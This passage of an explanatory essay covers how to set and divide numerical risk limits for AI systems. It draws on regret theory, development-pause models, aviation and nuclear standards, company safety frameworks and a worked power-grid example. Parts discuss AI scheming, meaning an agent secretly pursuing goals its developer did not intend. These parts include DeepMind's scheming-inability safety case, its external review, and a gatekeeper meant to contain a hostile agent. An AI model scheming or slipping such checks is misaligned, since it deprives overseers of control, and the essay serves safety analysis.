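μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its chance of getting through all T steps. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own, on the same sequence of situations. If the dispatcher's commands would give a 99% chance of ten years without a blackout and the agent's give 96%, the regret is 3 percentage points.

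In ordinary learning theory, regret is a sum of small losses, and an algorithm succeeds if the average loss per step shrinks to zero. That isn't enough here, because the total risk can grow even as the average shrinks. Suppose the agent's extra hazard over T commands is √T/1,000. After a million commands the total is 1, an average of one in a million per command. After 100 million the average is only one in ten million, but the total is 10, and the probability of a catastrophe has risen from 63% to 99.995%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to shrink to zero as T grows. They also require the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to shrink to zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

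Their first theorem is that no algorithm can do both in general. In the worst case, its regret approaches 1, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section is useless in the next. With a million steps, 30,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 29,000 sections and is wrong about half the time. Even if each wrong step adds only 1 in 120,000 to the risk on average, the total hazard is about 4, which means a 98% chance of catastrophe.

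The second theorem shows that the agent can succeed under stronger assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows, and the class is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. (Formally, it has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the situations aren't too concentrated.)
- Advice carries over to similar situations. If x and x′ are two situations, using the mentor's action for x′ in x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them, for some fixed number L.

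The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, which limits how often it disagrees with the mentor. It asks for help at random now and then, and also whenever a situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. This second habit limits how much harm each mistake can do. With n numbers describing each situation, regret shrinks roughly in proportion to

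T^(−1/(2n+1))

and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

These rates are slow. Without constants and logarithms, the regret factor for the grid agent's 3.65 million commands is about 0.0065 if one number describes each situation, and the agent asks about 8% of the time. With ten numbers, the factor is about 0.49 and it asks about 70% of the time. A real grid has thousands of relevant numbers, so the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle but gives the company no useful bound.

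Safety here is also measured only against the mentor. A dispatcher with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout at each command would almost certainly cause one within ten years, yet an agent that copied him perfectly would have zero regret. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid a use if no such mentor exists.

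An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not be of much use. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) add the aim of earning a high reward. They illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. They prove that, with a mentor and under similar assumptions, the agent's average shortfall in reward and its rate of questions both shrink to zero.

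Their regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and then chooses his own actions. Some earlier work compared the two only in situations the agent had reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because no action there is better than any other.

If no mentor is available, an agent could abstain whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. For the grid agent, that would mean handing control to something like the backup controller from the line model.

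### Keeping a risk ceiling and a deadline

For a company building more and more capable AI, waiting is not entirely safe either, because its existing models may already be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, models a lab that divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable AI and safety research. The hazard of losing control of AI is

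λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e⁻ˢ

F is the capability of the lab's best model, and Ḟ is how fast that capability is rising. The first term is state hazard, the risk from having a model that capable. The second is step hazard, the risk from advancing to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. With S fixed, slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged, so it helps only if the lab learns enough about safety in the extra time to outweigh the added state hazard.

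Suppose a regulator promises both to cap the monthly hazard and to set a deadline for each advance so that a rival can't overtake. Whether anyone can keep both promises depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured.

The paper's numbers are assumptions, not estimates. They mostly follow a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Other forecasts are far lower, and the median answers in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. The scenario caps the hazard at about 4.9% a month, shared by three companies, and the deadline allows 12 months of delay.

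Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months if the lab uses all its computing power for safety research, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, the lab cannot keep both promises under any policy.

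One policy that can work is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop AI along the original path, a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the lab needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. The lab can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services and get nothing for the first 30 months. Nobody knows whether another policy would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level.

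Other rules control how the lab uses its computing power instead of the hazard. Their dates don't depend on how productive safety research is, but the risk does. If safety research achieves nothing, they change the probability of catastrophe as follows, compared with full speed:

| Rule | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | +5.4 |
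| Capability researchers may use only models from 21 months earlier | +16.8 |
| Stop all research for the first 12 months | −4.7 |
| Move computing power from customers to safety research | 0 |

The first two rules make the lab spend longer with dangerous models without learning anything from the extra time. The early pause lowers the risk because the first model isn't very dangerous and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later gets through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

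A ceiling fixes the limit on the hazard and lets the delay vary. The paper's ceiling delays development by 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. It also limits total risk less than one might expect. A lab that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. The year-of-safety policy does much better only because its hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time, and a policy that stayed exactly at the ceiling would satisfy it equally well.

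The best time to pause depends on how well safety knowledge lasts. If early lessons still apply to later models, a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the start, and cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If half the knowledge is lost as models advance, and stronger models make research three times as productive, the best time to start is month 9.2. That is closer to Bostrom's advice, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once.

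The deadline stands in for a rival, which the model does not include. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds the rival to the same model of development, again in an illustrative scenario. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because most of its progress comes from the leader's ideas and it has fewer of them left to learn from as the gap closes. If the leader slows down alone while the other country races, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world. The leader therefore needs to minimise the risk of a catastrophe caused by any country, rather than only the risk from its own labs.

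A joint pause avoids this, but it gets harder to sustain because computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. After 24 months, catching up would take 5.7 months instead of 12, which leaves the other side less time to react. In the scenario, the agreement is worth its monitoring costs to both countries only until month 18.9. Verified safety research on both sides would extend that to month 25.5, and halving monitoring costs would extend it to month 31.8. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040.

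## Choosing a risk limit and dividing it up

So far the grid agent's limit of 1 in 100 has been arbitrary. A real regulator would have to choose a figure and defend it to the people who might lose power. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants have done this for decades, and people who propose limits for AI often start from their figures.

### One in a billion per flight hour

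The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the best-known limit in safety engineering. Its current guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets a maximum probability for each way an airliner's systems can fail, depending on how bad the result would be:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
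| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The figure in the last row goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. All system failures together should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every possible failure proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic types of failure and gave each an equal share:

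1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The famous number is therefore a hundredth of a larger limit, and it is based on some very rough estimates. The FAA has kept it because aircraft built this way have had an acceptable safety record.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in all. If one type of failure is exactly at the limit, the fleet has about a 9% chance of ever suffering it. If all 100 types are at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes is nine.

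Because nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, engineers work out which combinations of part failures would be catastrophic and calculate each combination's probability from the failure rates of the parts. The calculation often assumes the parts fail independently, so the FAA expects separate studies of anything that could disable several at once, such as a fire or a maintenance error.

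The FAA doesn't accept the calculation by itself. As a rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure seems. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion isn't enough.

The FAA sets no numerical limit for some equipment. Evacuations vary so much that it couldn't define scenarios for calculating the probability that certain cabin safety equipment fails, so it requires particular design features instead. For complex systems that depend on software, it also relies on checks of how the developers wrote and verified the requirements. The FAA intends its probabilities only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", and it is doubtful whether the failures of a general-purpose AI model fit that description.

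### Reactors and protective equipment

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose its limits by comparison with risks that people already face. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces how it arrived at two numerical objectives in 1986:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
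- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the first objective allows 5 in 10 million.

Deaths near a plant depend on the site as well as the reactor, so the NRC also uses figures for the plant itself. Serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years. An advisory committee also proposed a limit for containment, that no more than one core melt in ten should lead to a large release. A plant could meet the limits for core damage and containment and still exceed the limit for large releases. If it were exactly at the first two limits, it would have a large release once in 100,000 years, ten times the rate that the NRC's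 guideline allows.

Engineers can check these numbers by tracing how pumps, valves and operators might fail and adding up the probabilities of the sequences that end in a melted core. Even so, the NRC decided in 1990 that the results were too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. Plants have to follow the NRC's regulations, and the NRC uses the goals to judge whether those regulations are strict enough.

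The version of the goals that the NRC tried out from 1983 excluded sabotage because there was no basis for measuring the risk. An AI limit with the same exclusion would ignore deliberate misuse, which is a large part of what people worry about.

The electronics standard IEC 61508 sets limits for protective equipment. It has four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Equipment used only occasionally: chance of failing when needed | Equipment in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
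|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in a million |
| 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million |

In the ILO Encyclopaedia's account, which is based on an early draft of the standard, engineers analyse the hazards before choosing the level. Suppose a dangerous overload happens once a year, and the company will accept one resulting blackout in 1,000 years. The equipment that disconnects the line must then fail less than once in 1,000 overloads, which is level 3. The hourly limits apply to the whole protective system, according to Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)*, so a company can't show that it meets them by testing only its best component.

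The grid agent works continuously. A limit of 1 in 100 over ten years comes to about 1 in 8.8 million per hour, so if every dangerous failure caused a blackout, the agent would also need level 3.

### Stricter limits for larger disasters

A single limit takes no account of how large a disaster is. Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites often use a curve instead. On an F-N diagram, N is a number of deaths and F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The limit has the form

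F(N) ≤ C ÷ Nᵃ

where C sets how strict the limit is and a sets how quickly it tightens. If a is 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. If a is 2, they must be a hundred times rarer. A steep curve, as TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* points out, favours designs that can't kill many people at once.

Diagrams usually have two such lines. Risks above the upper line are intolerable, risks below the lower one are broadly acceptable, and operators must reduce risks in between as far as is reasonably practicable. The same kind of line can limit blackouts, measured by the number of people who lose electricity. If a grid regulator allows blackouts affecting at least a million people once in 1,000 years, a curve with a = 1 allows blackouts affecting at least 20 million once in 20,000 years.

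Regulators disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British regulator considered a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. A Swiss regulator set the corresponding limits for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. The Swiss limits are 100,000 times lower, and the difference between the activities hardly seems enough to explain that.

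A risk limit may also have little force in practice. One British criterion for sites with dangerous chemicals set the limit at one accident in 5,000 years that could harm 50 or more people. About 50 of roughly 1,400 sites exceeded it. Yet the policy in the British Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* was not to enforce reductions where the risk was purely "societal", meaning that many people could be harmed at once. Operators were only expected to make cheap improvements voluntarily.

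Limits on each person's risk can't replace limits on the risk of large disasters. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators limit any one person's risk of death to one in a million per year. An AI system with a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth would meet that limit for every person.

On an F-N curve, human extinction would count as eight billion deaths, 8 million times as many as 1,000. Extending the upper British line that far with a = 1 gives a yearly limit of about 1 in 80 billion, or about 1 in 800 million over a century. The median estimates of 5% to 10% for an AI catastrophe in surveys of researchers are tens of millions of times higher than that century limit. The Swiss line would give a limit 100,000 times stricter than the British one.

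This calculation is questionable, because regulators drew those lines for tunnels and tanker trucks. Anyone who counts future generations, as Bostrom did in 2013, would want a stricter limit. Anyone who thinks advanced AI could save billions of lives might accept a much looser one. Nobody could show that a system meets a limit of 1 in 80 billion anyway, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger. In practice, such a limit would therefore ban any AI system that could plausibly cause extinction.

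### Risk limits and capability thresholds

AI companies mostly avoid these difficulties by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. One example is being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Testers can check whether a model has reached a threshold without estimating how many people would try to misuse the model or how often they would succeed.

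Koessler and colleagues think companies should have both, and should use the risk limit to help set the capability threshold. They recommend that a company:

1. Choose a risk limit.
2. Map the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to the harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.

Suppose a new model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance that hackers cause a large blackout. About 20 groups a year try, and a tenth of them would use the model. If u is the amount by which the model raises a group's chance of success, the added risk is roughly

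20 × 0.1 × u

To stay within the limit, u can be at most 0.05 percentage points. The company would then look for the level of hacking skill at which a model gives that much help, and set the threshold there. If 200 groups are trying instead of 20, the threshold allows ten times too much help, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake.

The example also shows why a risk limit helps. Without one, a company might set its hacking threshold at a level that adds 1 in 100 to the yearly risk and its biology threshold at one that adds 1 in 100,000, and never notice the difference. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide, after an inconvenient result, that the risk was acceptable all along. And a limit leaves the company free to find the cheapest safeguards that work.

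But a company that can't change the limit has more reason to lower the risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or asking separate people about each step towards a disaster so that nobody controls the final figure. That makes deliberate manipulation harder but may not help with shared optimism. If five assessors each underestimate their step by a factor of two, the product of their estimates is 32 times too low.

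Koessler and colleagues think the main objection is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. They therefore advise companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and treat risk limits as one consideration among several. For example, exceeding a limit could oblige a company to notify its regulator or commission more tests, without automatically blocking a release. This seems a reasonable compromise for now, although a capability threshold derived from a poor risk estimate is no more reliable than the estimate.

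Laws have also used a cruder measure, the amount of computation needed to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Computation is easy to measure, but a model below the threshold can be dangerous and one above it harmless. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, reaches the same conclusion in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

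### What companies and laws promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They could define these by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) compares the policies that its members had written by June 2025. These are some of their conditions for going ahead with a model that has reached a capability threshold:

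| Company | Condition |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Anthropic | An assessment confirms that safeguards have reduced the risk adequately |
| Microsoft | Safeguards "effectively reduce potential harms" |
| Amazon | Safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks" |
| Meta | Depends on whether the remaining risk is "moderate", "high" or "critical" |

None of these conditions contains a probability. "Sufficiently" could mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in a million to another, and both could say that the company had kept its promise. The two AI Act provisions that Koessler and colleagues quote also give no number. One requires that the remaining risk of a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable", and the other requires that measures for the most powerful general-purpose models take account of the severity and probability of the risks.

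The companies also measure risk from different starting points. Several consider only marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to that from existing tools. This avoids blocking a model that adds no risk, but it allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose each new model may add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a disaster. After ten releases, the risk could be one percentage point higher even though every company kept to its limit.

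Measuring from a fixed date would prevent this. Anthropic's policy used 2023 as the baseline for judging a model's risk before safeguards. But a careful company may then have to hold back a model after less careful rivals have released similar ones. OpenAI's policy therefore allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor had released a comparable model without them, as long as this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google warned in its policy that its own measures might depend on what other companies did. Such exceptions are understandable, but Koessler and colleagues point out that each company could end up behaving recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

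Marginal risk should at least be stated as an absolute number. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Are numbers premature?

At the AI Action Summit, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought together people from AI companies, aviation and the nuclear industry. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants doubted that the risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power could be applied to AI. Frontier AI is new and constantly changing, there is little data on past incidents, and a general-purpose system can cause harm in far more ways than a reactor can.

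Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. The NRC's history supports them. A British engineer, F. R. Farmer, proposed a numerical limit for reactor accidents in 1967, eight years before anyone published a method for calculating the overall risk of US-style reactors. The NRC adopted its goals in 1986. Waiting for reliable estimates before discussing limits would have delayed the nuclear industry's work on them by years.

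But this answers the complaint about novelty better than the one about generality. A reactor is built to generate electricity, and engineers can list the main ways its core might melt. No comparable list exists for a model that millions of people use for purposes its developer never considered. Numerical limits may therefore work sooner for narrower systems such as the grid agent.

Another worry is that a figure such as 1 in 40,000 looks like a measurement even if somebody guessed it. Participants at the summit also noted that numbers can hide the value judgements behind a limit. HSE faced similar objections when it published its approach to nuclear risks. Many experts thought the figures were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to grasp. Some thought public discussion would only provoke objections about things that didn't really bother people. HSE answered that many people were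 worried, and ought to have an accurate account of the risks and how industry controls them.

A better response to the uncertainty than keeping quiet is to publish a range of estimates and say how the regulator will use it. Suppose engineers think that three estimates of the grid agent's risk are equally plausible: 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The middle estimate is well within a limit of 1 in 1,000, but the average, about 1 in 300, exceeds it because the worst estimate is so much larger than the others. Describing the risk only as "low" would hide this difference. The NRC chose to compare averages with its goals, while also requiring its staff to examine the main sources of uncertainty.

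### Dividing the limit

Different teams usually deal with different causes of harm, and each needs to know how much risk it is allowed. If the teams' shares add up to no more than the limit and each team keeps to its share, the total risk stays within the limit, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, divide a limit in this way for RobotCorp, a fictional maker of industrial robots that wants an AI agent to write its software. The chance that the agent causes unacceptable harm over three months must be below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one other casualty or a loss of more than $10 million. The limit is first split in half:

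1/10,000 = 1/20,000 (with human malice) + 1/20,000 (without it)

The half without malice is then split again:

1/20,000 = 1/40,000 (mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming)

Scheming here means that the agent secretly pursues a goal that the company didn't intend.

Barrett and colleagues assign every scenario to exactly one branch, and put those with several causes under the main one. The sum would still be a valid upper bound if a scenario were counted twice, but it might not be if one were left out. A scenario could be left out if, for example, an outsider tricks an agent that was already scheming, and the teams responsible for malice and scheming each leave the case to the other. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested their rule on mixed cases.

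The next split shows how easily the shares can add up to more than the limit. Harm from scheming could come through the code in the company's robots or through the agent's direct actions on company systems. The draft hasn't set shares for these two routes, but its target for the robot-code route is a risk below 1 in 40,000, which is the entire allowance for scheming. If the other route also used 1 in 40,000, the total risk would be 1.25 in 10,000, a quarter over the limit.

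If the company renewed the agent every three months for ten years at the same limit, the permitted risk would add up to about 0.4%. Barrett and colleagues count harm over the whole lifetime of the robots built with the agent's code, so three months without harm would be little evidence that the company had met its limit. They list as open problems that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 figure or assessed how confident the company can be of meeting it.

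Equal shares are simple, but they can be wasteful. US regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and the blast wave. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, according to Koessler and colleagues. A launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the other hazards passes the new rule. It would have failed the old one, even though its total risk of 80 in a million is below the 90 in a million that the three old limits added up to.

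With a single limit, one hazard can use up nearly all of the allowed risk. If the estimate for that hazard is too low, reducing the other risks can do little to make up for the error. For this reason, NRC staff proposed that no single major issue should account for more than about 10% of any objective.

The grid regulator could divide its limit of 1% over ten years like this:

| Cause of a large blackout | Share |
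|---|---|
| The agent issues a wrong command | 0.4% |
| Someone hijacks the agent | 0.2% |
| The agent fails to act in a storm | 0.2% |
| Causes that nobody has listed | 0.2% |

Nobody can show that the unlisted causes will stay within 0.2%. But reserving 0.2% for them forces the company to keep the known causes to 0.8%, and leaves some of the limit for any new cause it discovers.

Society would have to divide a limit between developers as well. If the acceptable risk of some AI disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year and there are five developers, each could have a share of 1 in 5,000. If a sixth joins, either everyone's share falls to 1 in 6,000 or the total exceeds the limit. The aviation limit, by contrast, applies per flight hour, so if air traffic doubles, the permitted number of accidents doubles too.

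### Who may set a limit for other people

Somebody therefore needs the authority to set the total and reduce the shares. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice, because the risk falls on the public. Companies already make these decisions implicitly each time they release a model, and they gain from the release. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, partly agrees, saying that deciding which risks are worth the benefits ultimately requires public debate and a wide range of participants.

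The NRC's process is a useful model. In 1981 it held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a draft for comment in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted the final goals in 1986. HSE also consulted the public on *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its general account of how it decides which risks are tolerable, and reported that most responses were favourable. Consultation gives people who would bear the risk a chance to object to a limit before anyone relies on it, though it doesn't prove that the limit is right.

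Regulators have usually chosen a risk limit in one of three ways, and each has problems for AI. One is to look at risks that people already accept, such as driving. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas someone killed in an AI-assisted attack may never have used AI. Another is to copy the limit from a different industry, as the NRC's advisory committee did when it based a proposed limit on deaths from coal pollution. That comparison is fair because coal plants and reactors both produce electricity, but no other industry produces quite what advanced AI might.

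Or they can weigh risks against benefits. Shipping regulators estimated how much benefit justifies the risk of one death by comparing aviation's revenue with its safety record. For AI, revenue would be a poor measure of benefit, since it may not include the value of a scientific discovery. An average over society also doesn't show who gains and who is harmed. Some limits take account of this, such as the stricter ones that US oil and gas facilities face where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons.

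The hardest part of choosing a risk limit for AI may be that the people at risk live everywhere. The NRC could define a reactor's neighbours as the people within one mile or ten, but a model released in California could help someone attack a power grid in Kenya, where residents had no say in the limit.

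## Writing a complete safety goal

A regulator with the authority to set a limit still has to write it down so that the company can't read it differently. "At most 1 in 100" is only one part of that. A precise safety goal has eleven elements, and leaving out any one of them causes its own kind of trouble:

| Element | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The harm | The company can cause ten outages of 900,000 people each and report no large blackouts |
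| The system and its copies | Readers take a bound for one agent as a bound for all forty |
| The conditions of use and any adversary | The company applies a bound from ordinary days to heatwaves and hackers |
| The baseline | Nobody knows whether to count a blackout that a hurricane would have caused anyway |
| The kind of claim | "Safe" can mean never, rarely enough or as rarely as possible |
| What the probability ranges over | "1 in 100" can mean one bad command in 100, or a 1 in 100 chance that every copy is dangerous |
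| The unit and horizon | "One in a million" can mean a negligible risk or a near-certain blackout |
| The limit | No result counts as a failure |
| The confidence required and the evidence accepted | The company can improve its bound by lowering the confidence level |
| The assumptions | A proof appears to cover situations that it excludes |
| What ends or reopens the claim | People go on relying on a bound for software that the company has since replaced |

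Not every goal needs all eleven. A guarantee contains no probability, so it needs no numerical limit or confidence level. A minimisation goal has a list of options instead of a limit.

Some elements of a safety goal can be stated in a single clause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's baseline, which counts an outcome only if nobody could achieve it without frontier AI (for example, with tools available as of 2021).

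### A published claim with gaps

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The argument is that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both great stealth and an understanding of its own situation, and that this model doesn't have both. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing it. Their report, also led by Barrett, is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). It praises the case as unusually explicit but finds many of the elements above missing or unclear.

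The abstract's claim that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of such harm is about probability, while the main claim in the argument's diagram, that it "could not" cause severe harm, is a guarantee. Neither claim includes a number. It's also unclear whether "the AI model" includes the tools and memory that people connect to it, and whether "internal deployment" means DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind extended the claim to "immediate successors" within four months, but gave no measurable condition that would end it sooner. The reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release or it was only research.

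DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They then argued that severe harm doesn't require stealth, and gave two examples: the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a software error in 2012 that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike example meets the $1 billion threshold, but the Knight Capital loss is less than half of it.

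A claim with gaps is also hard for anyone else to reuse. Barrett and colleagues concluded that RobotCorp, their fictional robot maker, couldn't rely on DeepMind's case when buying a coding agent based on the same model, partly because RobotCorp cares about losses of $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind's argument also depends on DeepMind's oversight of the model, which doesn't come with the purchase.

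### Converting one kind of claim into another

People often have evidence for one kind of claim and need another. A proof relative to a model becomes a bound on real harm only when the company adds the chance that the model is wrong. At its most pessimistic, the formula of Ord and colleagues for flawed arguments gives

P(harm) ≤ b + q

where b is the bound proved in the model, which is 0 for a complete proof, and q is the chance that the model's assumptions fail at some point during the period.

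For the single power line, a million clean measurements are still consistent with the proof's 3-point assumption about demand failing about 11 times in ten years. The upper limit on q is therefore 100%, so the proof gives no useful bound on real overloads. To lower that limit to 1% by measurement alone, the company would need about 1.1 billion clean intervals, or 3,000 years of measurements at 1,000 a day. It would do better to make the assumption true, for example by installing equipment that stops the steelworks from drawing extra power too quickly. Then q depends mostly on how often that equipment fails, which engineers can test.

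Converting a per-use bound into a lifetime bound requires the number of uses. If each command has at most a 1 in 363 million chance of causing the blackout, 3.65 million commands over ten years give a bound of about 1%. If the company later lets the agent issue 5,000 commands a day instead of 1,000, the ten-year figure rises to about 5%, even though the per-command bound still holds. In the other direction, a ten-year bound of 1% implies only that each command has at most a 1% chance of causing the blackout, because nearly all the risk could lie in one command, such as the first one after a storm.

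A safety goal also needs to state how many copies of the system it covers. If the limit for forty regional agents together is 1%, an equal share for each is 1 in 4,000. Testing each region separately against that share would take about 12,000 ten-year runs per region without a failure for 95% confidence. If the company simulates all forty regions together, 300 failure-free runs are enough for the same confidence in the 1% limit, with a fortieth of the computing. The joint runs would also include blackouts that the agents cause by interacting.

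Choosing the safest design doesn't by itself limit the risk, because all the options could be dangerous. But if the company knows the risk of one option on its list, the safest option can't be riskier than that. For example, if keeping the human operators carries a 2% risk over ten years, the safest option carries at most a 2% risk over the same period.

Bounds don't show which option is safest, either. One design might have a bound of 0.2% and another 0.4% only because the company tested the first one twice as much.

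### The grid agent's goal in full

All three versions of the grid agent's goal can share these definitions:

- **Harm:** B happens if more than a million people are without power at the same moment, at any time in the ten years.
- **System:** one trained agent, together with its gatekeeper, backup controller, demand forecasts, alarms and the staff on duty.
- **Use:** this company's grid, with at most 1,000 commands a day.
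- **Baseline:** none. Every such blackout counts, whatever caused it.
- **End:** the claim expires after ten years. It reopens if the company changes the agent, its permissions or the grid, or finds that an assumption is false.

As a guarantee, the goal is:

> B does not happen in any course of events where every line starts at 80% of its rated load or less, demand never moves a line's load by more than 3 points between commands, switches work at loads up to 95%, sensors read correctly, and lines fail only through overload.

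This covers a hostile agent, because the gatekeeper checks whatever the agent proposes. It doesn't cover a tree that falls on a line or an outsider who falsifies the sensor readings.

Only a proof could support this claim, because passing tests can't show that it holds in every case. The company would need certificates for every line, including those that receive redirected load, and so far it has one for a single line. It would also have to prove that the agent can't disconnect a million people itself. One blackout in a test that satisfied the assumptions would refute the claim.

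As a limit, the goal is:

> For this trained agent, the probability of B over ten years is at most 1%, accounting for variation in weather, demand, equipment faults, attacks and the agent's own random choices. Wrong commands may contribute at most 0.4%, hijacking 0.2%, failures to act in a storm 0.2%, and unlisted causes 0.2%. Bounds from tests must have a confidence level of at least 95%.

Simulated runs can provide evidence about wrong commands and failures to act, which together have a share of 0.6%. But in the example used for He and colleagues' method, errors in the simulated agent could add 0.2% and errors in its simulated surroundings 0.4%. Together these use up the entire share, so no number of clean runs would be enough. If the company halves the error in the simulated surroundings, 0.2% is left for the tests, which then need about 1,500 clean runs.

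The rest of the limit is harder to support. Ordinary runs provide no evidence about hijacking. The company could hire experts to attack the system, but their failure to break in wouldn't show how likely a different attacker is to succeed. Nobody can test for unlisted causes. So 0.4 percentage points of the 1% rest on judgement, and the regulator should say so when it publishes the limit.

As minimisation, the goal is:

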